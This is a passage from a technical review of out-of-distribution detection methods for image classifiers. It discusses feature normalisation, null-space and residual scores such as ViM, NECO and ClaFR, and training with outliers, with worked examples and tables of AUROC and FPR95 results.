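Yang and colleagues' description is closer to a follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), which normalises the features only in training and uses their original length as the detection score, much as T2FNorm does. They argue that cross-entropy pushes the class means towards equal lengths, and that the network meets this condition by producing features of similar length for any input. In a ResNet-18 trained without normalisation, features had nearly the same average length for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images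 and pure noise. Normalisation makes the lengths equal automatically, so the original lengths can vary. With length as the score, normalising in training raised AUROC from 77.8% to 97.4% on house numbers and from 81.0% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100.

The follow-up also offers an explanation of why known features grow longer than unknown ones when the loss ignores length. The gradient then has no component along the feature vector, so each step moves the vector at right angles to itself. By Pythagoras, such a step of length 1 lengthens a vector of length 10 to about 10.05. Features that training adjusts many times therefore become long, while the feature vectors of images that share few of those features stay short.

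Haas and colleagues checked this by grouping training images by the final length of their features, and found that the longest features had changed most. The check is weak because they measured absolute change, which is larger for long vectors even if all vectors change by the same percentage. Training also updates the weights and moves the features only indirectly, so the steps are only roughly sideways.

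Normalisation does not always improve detection. With TinyImageNet as the known data, it raised a ResNet-18's AUROC on house numbers from 65.7% to 85.4%, but AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 63.5% to 62.0%, and classification accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%.

LogitNorm normalises the logits, but *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* finds that features collapse under it. The paper adds a term that makes the loss sensitive to distances between features, which improved detection with a wide range of scores. This suggests that LogitNorm's features had lost information those scores could use.

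### Networks that preserve distances

Stopping the network from mapping different images to the same features can also preserve its response to unfamiliar inputs. DUQ, which Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises the network during training if its output changes too little or too much when the input changes. It classifies an input by its distance to each class's centre. SNGP, which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced the same year, limits how far each layer can stretch its input and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

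SNGP's limit works because a ResNet block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction for two inputs never differs by more than a fraction c of the distance between them, then

(1 − c) × distance before ≤ distance after ≤ (1 + c) × distance before

and the block can't merge two different inputs. To keep c small, SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which caps the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch any vector.

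The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5 and eight blocks, two inputs could end up at 0.4% of their original distance. The guarantee also fails wherever the network reduces the number of dimensions, because no continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features can keep every pair of images apart. Pixel distance is also a poor indicator of whether an image shows a new class.

The 2022 preprint reports that DUQ-style penalties can make training unstable. It also tested spectral normalisation as part of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a simpler method that keeps an ordinary classifier. The figures are average AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with images of house numbers as the unknown inputs. The second change replaces ReLUs with a version that lets some negative signal through and also changes how the network shrinks its feature maps.

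| Changes to the network | Features not normalised | Features normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Modified ReLUs and pooling | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Both | 91.2 | 93.8 |

Spectral normalisation added 1.3 and 2.3 points on its own, but it made almost no difference once the features were normalised (+0.2 and −0.6). Here, normalising the features, a one-line change, helped more than spectral normalisation, which is designed to preserve distances. The experiment covered only far unknowns and one small network, so it is weak evidence of how DUQ or SNGP would perform on near unknowns such as foxes.

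### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different parts of the feature space. NC1 covers only the class subspace, and the energy score depends almost entirely on it. Harun and colleagues' results therefore concern how tightly the known classes cluster in the few dimensions they occupy. Effective rank and distance scores also cover the spare dimensions, where Yang and colleagues find the damage. A network can be tightly collapsed by NC1 and still react to unknown inputs in the spare dimensions.

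The variety of the known data also matters. A network that has to recognise laptops, mushrooms and dozens of dog breeds needs features for many shapes and textures, some of which will respond to a flower or an aircraft, while a network that only sorts colon tissue needs far fewer. Supervised contrastive training moved unknown images well away from the known classes in Ming and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10, but it made detection worse on the single-domain benchmarks, perhaps also because their known data is less varied. On those benchmarks, with the Mahalanobis distance, the share of known inputs flagged as unknown rose from 25.6% under cross-entropy to 32.0% under supervised contrastive training.

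Training can help or hurt detection in the same model, depending on the kind of unknown input. Training DINOv2 on one domain made it better at detecting new classes in that domain but much worse at detecting inputs from other domains. An engineer who expects both kinds of input could keep the frozen model as a second detector, though this would require running two networks.

An engineer can easily check whether a network still responds in its spare dimensions by passing held-out known images and a varied set of unrelated images through it and comparing the lengths of their components in those dimensions. If the unrelated images' components are not longer, a score based on that length cannot separate the two groups, and fixing this requires changing the training. If they are longer, far unknowns should be detectable, but near unknowns have to be tested separately, with their own images.

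## Reading the spare dimensions at test time

The last layer turns d features into C logits, so when d is larger than C, some changes to the features don't affect the logits. In z = Wh + b, adding a vector v to the features h changes the logits by Wv. The vectors with Wv = 0 form the null space of W, which has at least d − C dimensions. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, that is at least 1,048 of the 2,048 feature dimensions. Raising all the logits equally also leaves the softmax output unchanged, which adds one more direction.

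Take a network with two classes and three features, whose last layer copies the first two features and drops the third. A known input has features (4, 0, 0.1) and an unknown one has (4, 0, 3).

| | Known input | Unknown input |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Energy score | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Third feature | 0.1 | 3 |
| Length of the first two features / total length | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

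No formula applied to these logits can separate the two inputs, but the third feature separates them easily if the network still responds along it after training.

### Two kinds of null space

The term "null space" first had a different meaning in this field. In *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*, Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2013) looked for directions along which training images of the same class are identical but the classes differ. When there are fewer training images than features, there are C − 1 such directions, and projecting onto them reduces each class to a single point. A kernel, which implicitly gives every image a very large number of features, makes this possible for larger training sets. The detector flags a new image if its projection is far from every class point. These directions lie in the null space of the within-class variation and play the role of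 the class subspace, so they are nearly the opposite of the directions that have no effect on the last layer's output.

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the null space of the network's own layers. Their score, NuSA, is in the last row of the table above. They also added the share it measures to the training loss as a penalty, hoping to push everything except the known classes into the null space. The detector flags inputs whose share is low, but the penalty lowers the share for known inputs too, so the scheme depends on the classification loss to keep their share high.

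In tests on all 252 ways of splitting CIFAR-10 into five known and five unknown classes, NuSA beat several stand-alone outlier detectors but lost to three others, including nearest-neighbour distance and the local outlier factor. The features came from a Wide ResNet trained on all ten classes, so they already distinguished the supposedly unknown ones. This probably inflated the results of every method in the comparison.

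### ViM turns the residual into a logit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the ignored part with the logits. The name is short for virtual-logit matching, and the method has four steps:

1. Add W⁺b to every feature vector, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, so that the logits no longer need a bias.
2. Find the D directions in which the training features are largest, called the principal subspace. Whatever part of a feature vector lies outside it is the residual r.
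3. Divide the average largest logit on training images by the average length of r. The result is a constant, α.
4. For a new input, append α‖r‖ to the logits as the logit of a virtual "unknown" class and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score.

Here a high score means "unknown". With the sign flipped, ViM ranks inputs in the same order as

energy score − α‖r‖

In the small example, suppose the largest logit averages 4 on known inputs and the residual averages 0.1, so α is 40. The known input then scores 4.02 − 4 = 0.02, and the unknown one scores 4.02 − 120, or about −116.

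The residual depends on the training features, not on the weights of the last layer, so ViM can work even when that layer has no null space. This may be the case for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has 768 features for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ViM sets D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the rest, which leaves 256 residual directions in ViT-B/16.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. The table lists AUROC in per cent, with the test sets in order of average residual length.

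| Unknown images | Residual length | Residual alone | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 83.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 89.3 |

ViM beat both of its components on every set, and its average of 90.9% was 4.3 points above that of the next best method, the Mahalanobis distance. The residual alone did better on sets where the residuals were longer. On iNaturalist, where they were shortest, two methods that did not use the residual outperformed ViM. One of them was ReAct, which clips unusually large features before computing the energy score. The results on ImageNet-O make the residual look somewhat better than it is, because the dataset's creators chose images that fool existing detectors.

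On ViT-B/16, which was pre-trained on a much larger set of classes, the energy score already averaged 94.9%, and ViM raised the average only to 96.2%.

### NECO measures a share instead of a length

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, also find a principal subspace from the training features, but they score an input by the share of its length inside that subspace:

NECO = (length of the part inside / total length) × largest logit

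If the first two features span the subspace, the small example gives 4.00 for the known input and 3.20 for the unknown one. The largest logit adds information about the classes that the share leaves out.

The method relies on the observation that, as training continues toward neural collapse, the average feature vector of a set of unknown images becomes nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that under complete collapse this average has a share of zero, but they acknowledge that the theorem does not cover individual images. For example, two unknown inputs at (4, 0, 3) and (−4, 0, 3) each have a share of 0.8, although their average, (0, 0, 3), has a share of zero.

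NECO was compared with other scores on two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five sets of unknown images.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| Maximum logit | 33.1 | 67.2 |
| NuSA | 36.7 | 88.5 |
| ViM | 29.5 | 69.8 |
| NECO | 27.5 | 59.2 |

NECO had the lowest FPR95 on both networks, though two other methods had a slightly higher AUROC on SwinV2. It did less well on unknowns close to the training data. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO raised AUROC over the softmax score from 77.3% to 88.6% on house numbers, but lowered it from 75.4% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10 images.

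### Splitting the features by the last layer's weights

ViM and NECO need training images to find the subspace. The weights of the last layer offer another way to divide the features, through their singular value decomposition:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each singular value in Σ is the factor by which the last layer scales the corresponding direction. A direction with a singular value of zero is in the null space. If the singular value is 0.01, the direction has almost no effect on the logits, because moving a feature vector 3 units along it changes them by only 0.03. It can therefore make sense to treat directions with very small singular values as part of the null space too.

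*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ClaFR, which uses only these weights. ClaFR keeps just enough of the strongest directions for their singular values to add up to 90% of the total. It then scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures how much of that length lies in the directions it kept. This is NuSA's share with the weakest directions left out. ClaFR suits cases where privacy rules make the training data unavailable. It took 0.012 milliseconds per image and 12 megabytes of storage, compared with 8.26 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes for nearest-neighbour search.

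The printed algorithm computes the rescaled features but uses the original ones in the final formula. Without the rescaling, both inputs in the small example score 4, so the method fails on the kind of input it should catch.

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K using a contrastive loss, ClaFR had an average FPR95 of 41.8%, against 48.8% for the next best method and 68.4% for ViM. Because of that loss, these figures are not comparable with those for ordinary ResNet-50s. On MobileNet with standard weights, ClaFR beat nearest-neighbour search by only two points (54.2% against 56.2%).

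Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use both sides of the split. Their method, ActSub, divides the directions so that the two parts of a training image's features have about the same length on average. It then scores each part differently:

- For the part that the last layer mostly ignores, it finds the most similar images in a random tenth of the training set and averages their cosine similarities.
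- For the other part, which they call decisive, it applies SCALE, an earlier method that rescales the features, and then computes the energy score.

The final score multiplies the two, after raising the first to a power that Zöngür and colleagues tune on validation data. They argue that the loss does not act on the ignored directions, so in those directions the network behaves like one with random weights, which can still distinguish many kinds of image. They leave weight decay out of this argument, although it does act on the layers that produce the features.

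They ran each part separately on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, all features | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| SCALE, all features | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| Ignored part alone | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| Decisive part alone, with SCALE | 84.9 | 93.6 |
| ActSub, both parts | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The ignored part detected far unknowns well and near unknowns poorly. On near unknowns, ActSub's gain over SCALE came from removing the ignored part before the rescaling. Adding its score back lowered AUROC slightly but improved FPR95 from 56.4% to 52.6%. The ignored part's weakness on near unknowns is roughly what one would expect, since a fox differs from a husky mostly in features that matter for telling dogs apart.

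The ignored part was also unreliable on its own. On MobileNetV2, it averaged 76.2% AUROC, below the plain softmax score's 78.4%, while the decisive part alone reached 95.0%.

Zöngür and colleagues also tried splitting the features by variance, as ViM does. The low-variance part gave an AUROC of only 71.6% on far unknowns, partly because of the direction that raises all the logits equally. This direction has no effect on the softmax output, but training images vary greatly along it, so the split puts it in the high-variance part. Moving it to the low-variance part raised the AUROC to 90.6%.

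### Scoring the two parts on separate scales

A distance computed from all the features can mask a small residual outside the principal subspace, even when that residual distinguishes an unknown input from known ones. Suppose a known input is typically about 1 from its nearest neighbours inside the subspace and 0.02 from them outside it. An unknown input at 1 inside and 0.5 outside has a total distance of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, only about 12% more than the known input's. But its distance outside the subspace is 25 times the typical value.

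*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces dual-space kNN, which runs nearest-neighbour search twice. The method scales the features to length 1 and splits them by variance into two parts. It adds the training mean back to each part, rescales each to length 1 and finds the distance to the k-th nearest training image. It then standardizes each distance using its mean and standard deviation on known data, and averages the two results.

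They attribute the hidden residuals to neural collapse, but a residual stays hidden only if the network has collapsed more outside the subspace than inside it. If collapse were complete, known inputs would be at distance zero from their neighbours, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour search would detect any residual.

The headline result is for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on handwritten digits, where dual-space kNN cut FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%. The energy score, which needs no neighbours or second subspace, already achieved 0.01% on the same test, so the new method mostly repaired a weakness of nearest-neighbour search. For photographs with added Gaussian noise, Peng and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.9% against 79.7% for the softmax score, but ordinary nearest-neighbour search reached 93.4%.

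*MaRS* (2026) weights each residual direction separately by using the Mahalanobis distance on the residual. In a test on microscope images, the ratio of unknown to known residual energy was 1.64 times higher in the directions where known images varied least than in the others. Plain residual length counts all directions equally, so it gives the most informative ones too little weight. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) disturbs the features along the spare directions instead of measuring them, and also requires no retraining.

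The methods differ most in what an engineer has to have at hand:

| Method | How it divides the features | What it needs | How it sets the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Variance of training features | A sample of training images | 1,000 or 512, depending on d |
| NECO | Variance of training features | The training set | Chosen by the user |
| ClaFR | Last layer's weights | The weights only | 90% of the singular values' sum |
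| ActSub | Last layer's weights | A tenth of the training set, and validation data | Two parts of equal average length |
| Dual-space kNN | Variance of training features | Stored features of the whole training set | C − 1, or 95% of the variance |

### FEVER-OOD tries to remove the blind spot

Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, start from the same algebra and draw the opposite conclusion. If a known and an unknown input differ only by a vector in the null space, they have the same energy score, so the null space is a weakness of that score. They point out a second weakness as well. Among changes of length t that lie entirely outside the null space, the smallest effect on the logits is

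smallest change in logits = t × σ_min

where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value of W. If σ_min is tiny, a large difference in features may barely move the energy.

Both of their remedies involve retraining. One inserts a linear layer before the last layer to reduce the features to r dimensions. The other adds a penalty of λ/σ_min to the loss to raise the smallest singular value, σ_min. They applied these remedies to methods that already train the energy score with synthetic outliers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 over five runs for one of those methods, VOS, on CIFAR-10.

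| Features before the last layer | Directions it must ignore | Penalty on σ_min | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (original) | 118 | No | 33.7% ± 2.2 | 92.2% |
| 128 | 118 | Yes | 33.2% ± 3.2 | 92.9% |
| 96 | 86 | Yes | 28.2% ± 4.2 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 54 | Yes | 28.9% ± 3.9 | 94.6% |
| 32 | 22 | Yes | 28.3% ± 3.3 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 0 | No | 37.6% ± 4.0 | 92.7% |

A moderate reduction helped, but the size of the null space doesn't explain the pattern. The best network still had an 86-dimensional null space, while the one with no null space had the worst FPR95 and lost almost three points of classification accuracy. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that ten dimensions leave too little room to generate useful synthetic outliers.

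The reasoning also has a gap, because two consecutive linear layers amount to one. The network still maps its original 128 features to ten logits and ignores at least 118 directions. The extra layer only moves the loss of information one step earlier, so any benefit has to come from training. It may come from the synthetic outliers that VOS creates in feature space. If an outlier differs from known inputs only in ignored directions, it has the same energy as they do, and training can't separate them. With fewer ignored directions, more of the outliers are useful for training.

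Results on larger tasks were similarly mixed. On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, reducing 512 features to 100 and adding the penalty lowered FPR95 from 39.3% to 36.5%. The penalty alone raised it to 65.3%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues think the penalty disturbed the pre-trained last layer.

Reading the ignored directions and shrinking them can both make sense, because they suit different scores. ViM works better when an unknown input leaves a large residual. The energy score can't use a residual, so whatever distinguishes an unknown input in the features has to affect the logits. In the small example, training might change the first row of W from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, −0.5). The first logit would then be 3.95 for the known input and 2.5 for the unknown one, and the energy score would separate them on its own. But a loss computed only on known inputs does little to encourage that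 change, which is why FEVER-OOD builds on training with outliers.

If a network is already trained and its features are accessible, using the residual is simpler. An engineer who already plans to train with outliers and the energy score can try adding a narrower layer with almost no extra work. The two methods can also be used together, because a detector can compute the residual of the features that enter the added layer.

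### The same method on another network

The gains from the spare dimensions often do not carry over. The table shows average FPR95 (%) from Peng and colleagues' experiments.

| Known data and network | Energy | ReAct | ViM | kNN | Dual-space kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 23.3 | 23.5 | 18.4 | 30.3 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 50.6 | 50.5 | 86.2 | 36.8 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 68.3 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 23.4 | 17.6 |
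| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 91.0 | 68.5 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 57.1 | 54.6 |

With the same network design, ViM ranked second on CIFAR-10 but accepted 86% of unknown images on CIFAR-100. Its constant α may partly explain the difference. Peng and colleagues found that the variance inside the principal subspace was 28 times the variance outside it on CIFAR-10 and 490 times on CIFAR-100. When known images have smaller residuals, α is larger, which gives the residual more weight relative to the energy score. This hurts detection unless unknown images have clearly longer residuals than known ones.

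The choice of D probably also matters. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so ViM's default D of 512 would leave no residual, and anyone testing it on this network has to pick another value. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, Ben Ammar and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 67.3% for ViM on a ResNet-18, while Peng and colleagues measured 92.8%. Each team trained its own networks, so D may not explain the whole difference.

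Dual-space kNN improved on ordinary nearest-neighbour search in every row, but its large gains shrank on ImageNet, where FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%. ReAct had a slightly lower FPR95 (53.6%), although dual-space kNN had the higher AUROC (85.2% against 84.0%). Within the ImageNet average, FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 47.0% on iNaturalist but rose from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O and from 11.9% to 15.9% on textures. The gain on handwritten digits also depended on the network, and on DenseNet-101 FPR95 for digits rose from 1.6% to 5.5%.

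*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) starts from this inconsistency. Nearest-neighbour search had an average AUROC of 81.5% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 but 44.8%, worse than chance, on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. CORE adds the energy score to a second score based on the direction of the residual instead of its length. It computes the residual by removing the component of each input's feature vector along the predicted class's row of W, then compares the residual's direction with the average for that class. The residual still contains the directions of the other classes, so it occupies a much larger space than the null space.

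CORE averaged 84.9% over five combinations of network and known data, compared with 83.6% for the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features and 81.0% for the maximum logit. It ranked first in three of the five. But CORE ignores the length of the residual, so it gives both inputs in the small example the same score. Their residuals both point along the third feature, one with length 0.1 and the other with length 3.

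## Training with outlier examples and reserved outputs

The weakest step in the argument for margins was the assumption that unknown inputs stay in place while known inputs move away. A loss computed only on known classes can't ensure this. Adding outlier examples, which are training inputs from no known class, allows the loss to enforce a gap between known and unknown inputs as well as between known classes. But it enforces that gap only for the outliers in the training set. If those are photographs of furniture, the loss doesn't determine the network's output for an unknown input such as a photograph of a fox.

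### An extra output for everything else

The simplest method adds one output, usually called a background class, and assigns every outlier to it. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on C + 1 classes. Suppose a fox serves as an outlier and gets logits of 5, 0 and −2 for husky, malamute and tabby, and 8 for background. Its background probability is 0.95, so its loss is 0.05. The system can reject the fox without a threshold because background has the highest probability.

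Object detectors, which have to ignore most of each picture, commonly reserve a single output for background. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that this requires the features of all outliers to lie in one region of feature space. The network has to bring together a fox, which shares fur and a snout with a husky, and a bicycle, which shares almost nothing with either animal. Other unknown inputs may land outside that region.

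### Equal probabilities and short features

Dhamija and colleagues keep the C known outputs and train the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all of them. Their Entropic Open-Set loss is ordinary cross-entropy for known images. For an outlier it is

outlier loss = −[log p(1) + … + log p(C)] / C

which is lowest, at log C, when every probability is 1/C. For the fox with logits of 5, 0 and −2, the loss is 4.01, and the minimum for three classes is 1.10.

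Outlier Exposure, the best-known method of this kind, uses the same loss except for how much weight the outliers get. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write Outlier Exposure's outlier term as the divergence between a uniform distribution and the network's probabilities. This equals the formula above minus log C, a constant that does not affect training.

If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of length zero produces equal logits. So does a long vector in the null space of W, which means that the loss does not force outliers to have short features. The Objectosphere loss adds that requirement with two further penalties:

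known image: λ × max(0, ξ − ‖h‖)²

outlier: λ × ‖h‖²

With ξ = 50, a known image whose features have length 40 adds 100λ to the loss, and an outlier of length 3 adds 9λ. This penalty creates a margin in feature length. It also shrinks the outliers' components in the spare dimensions, which works against scores such as ViM that rely on unknown inputs having long residuals. Dhamija and colleagues instead suggest multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length, listed as the scaled score in the table below.

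The losses were tested on two networks. One had two features in its penultimate layer and classified MNIST digits, with handwritten letters from the NIST collection as outliers. The other was a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, trained on CIFAR-10 with half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as outliers. The table gives the percentage of known images that the system accepted and classified correctly at the threshold where it accepted 1% of the unknown images.

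| Known data | Unknown images | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 | – |
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 | – |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 43.3 |
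| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

The Devanagari result is impressive because the script was absent from training. NotMNIST is a weaker test because it also consists of Latin letters, though printed ones. The gains were much smaller on photographs, and on house numbers the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than ordinary training.

On digits, the Objectosphere loss improved very little on the Entropic Open-Set loss, and with some random starting weights it did no better at all. Dhamija and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional feature space may be responsible. The algebra supports this explanation, because a last layer with two features and ten outputs normally has no null space, so the network can equalise an outlier's logits only by shortening its features. With ordinary training, known features were on average 2.9 times as long as unknown ones. The Entropic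 Open-Set loss raised this ratio to 33, and the Objectosphere loss raised it only to 35. With 1,024 features and ten classes, at least 1,014 directions have no effect on the logits, so an outlier can have equal logits and still have long features, and an explicit penalty on length can make more difference.

The Objectosphere loss also has two settings, λ and ξ. To choose them, Dhamija and colleagues recommend training with half of the outlier classes and comparing settings on the other half.

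### A margin in entropy

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018), Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues take their outliers from the known classes. They divide CIFAR-100 into five random groups of 20 classes and train five networks. Each network learns to classify 80 of the classes and treats the remaining 20 as outliers.

The loss compares entropies. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

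H = −[p(1) log p(1) + … + p(C) log p(C)]

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log C when the classes share it equally. The method adds this term to cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight:

max(0, m + average H of known images − average H of outliers)

with m = 0.4. If known images average 0.1 and outliers 0.3, the term is 0.2. It disappears once the outliers average 0.5, although the maximum for 80 classes is 4.38. Because the term uses averages, some outliers can still get confident predictions after it has disappeared.

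At test time, the detector computes a score from each network's maximum probability and entropy, then averages the scores over the five networks. An unknown image should score as unfamiliar on all five, while a known image should do so only on the one network that left out its class.

Increasing the entropy gap only up to a margin worked better than increasing it without limit. With scenes from iSUN as the unknown images, the margin raised AUROC from 88.3% to 95.7% and classification accuracy from 73.0% to 80.0%. Vyas and colleagues attribute the lower scores without the margin to overfitting.

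An extra output for the left-out classes did much worse, with an AUROC of 69.0% and an accuracy of 54.2%. This may be partly because low entropy can count as a sign that an image is known under this score, and entropy is also low when the network confidently assigns an unknown image to the extra class. The researchers tuned their settings on iSUN, so the comparison between losses is more reliable than the absolute figures.

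### Two classifiers trained to disagree

Yu and Aizawa, in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, give one network two last layers. Both start from different random weights and learn to classify the known images. Fine-tuning then brings in unlabelled images, some known and some unknown, and adds the loss

max(0, m − average over unlabelled images of [H(p₁) − H(p₂)])

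where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two layers and m is 1.2. This pushes the first layer towards equal probabilities and the second towards confidence in one class. Cross-entropy on labelled images keeps both layers confident about known classes, so the disagreement should develop mainly on unknown images.

The detector sums the absolute differences between the two layers' class probabilities. With ten classes, this distance is 1.8 when one layer gives every class equal probability and the other gives a single class all of it, and 0 when the two layers' probabilities are identical. A threshold of 1.0 separated known from unknown images well.

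FPR95 was at most 1.9% in every test with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known data, but the unlabelled training images were also the test images. The results therefore show how well the method sorts a collection it has already trained on, which is useful for cleaning up a backlog of uploaded photographs. They are weak evidence of how well it detects unknowns among new inputs.

Yu and Aizawa also trained with crops from TinyImageNet and tested on crops of LSUN scenes. At the best threshold, the average of the two error rates was 0.5%, and it was 0.7% when the two sets were swapped. The method transferred between these sets, but both consist of small crops from larger photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise cropping instead of unfamiliar objects.

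The two-classifier method did less well in a harder comparison, on near unknowns for CIFAR-10. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists its AUROC there as 89.2%, only 1.5 points above the softmax score with ordinary training. Fine-tuning also lowered classification accuracy by 5% in Yu and Aizawa's tests. They suggest keeping the original network to choose the class, which adds some running time.

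### Two thresholds for the energy score

Liu and colleagues use outliers to train the energy score directly. Their extra loss sets a minimum score a for known images and a lower maximum score b for outliers:

known image: max(0, a − energy score)²

outlier: max(0, energy score − b)²

With a = 15 and b = 5, the known CIFAR-10 image, whose energy score is 11.19, contributes (15 − 11.19)² = 14.5 to the loss. The house-number image, whose score is 7.11, would contribute (7.11 − 5)² = 4.5 if it were used as an outlier. Training adds a tenth of this loss to cross-entropy.

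A single margin could instead require each known image to score a fixed amount above each outlier. Liu and colleagues tried this and found that the difference between the scores could settle while the scores themselves kept drifting. Cross-entropy can't stop the drift because it does not determine the level of the energy. Using separate thresholds for known images and outliers sets both that level and the gap. The paper's lists of candidate thresholds appear to be swapped, since the formula requires the values listed for outliers to apply to known images, and vice versa.

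The researchers fine-tuned a Wide ResNet for ten epochs, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. The table gives averages over six sets of unknown images, with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

| Training | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum softmax probability | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary | Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | Maximum softmax probability | 8.5% | 98.3% |
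| Energy loss with outliers | Energy | 3.3% | 98.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from training with outliers, since Outlier Exposure already reduces FPR95 to 8.5%. The last step changes both the loss and the score, so the energy loss may not account for all of the gain from that step. When Wan and colleagues changed only the score from softmax to energy on a CIFAR-100 network trained with Outlier Exposure, FPR95 on far unknowns fell from 54.8% to 50.6%.

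### Whether outliers should get equal probabilities

A school bus is not a truck, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. Outlier Exposure ignores this and trains the network to give both classes the same probability. Wan and colleagues argue that such targets erase useful information and can shrink the gap between known and unknown inputs. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), uses a softened version of the network's own output as the target:

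target = softmax(z / T)

With T = 5, the fox's logits of 5, 0 and −2 give a target of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 instead of one third each. Husky still has a higher probability than tabby, but the target is much less confident. T is also learned during training, with a second loss term that pulls the softened target towards equal probabilities.

The theory behind AOE is weaker than the paper suggests. Equal probabilities already give the outliers themselves the lowest possible score, measured as maximum softmax probability. Wan and colleagues' main theorem sets an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of known images and outliers. The limit includes two subtracted terms that depend on how far the outliers' top logit leads the runner-up. They conclude that shrinking this lead too much narrows the gap. In the range their proof assumes, however, both terms get smaller as the lead shrinks,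 so less is subtracted and the theorem supports equal probabilities. With ten classes and a variance of 1, the terms add up to 0.321 when the average lead is 1 and to 0.145 when it is 0.

Whenever T is above 1, each new target is softer than the current output, so AOE also eventually approaches equal probabilities, but more slowly. Any benefit must come from how this slower approach affects the known images, or unknown images outside the training set.

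The experiments show a benefit. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for a ResNet-18. ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. The T2FNorm row shows how well a network can perform when trained without outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax score | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
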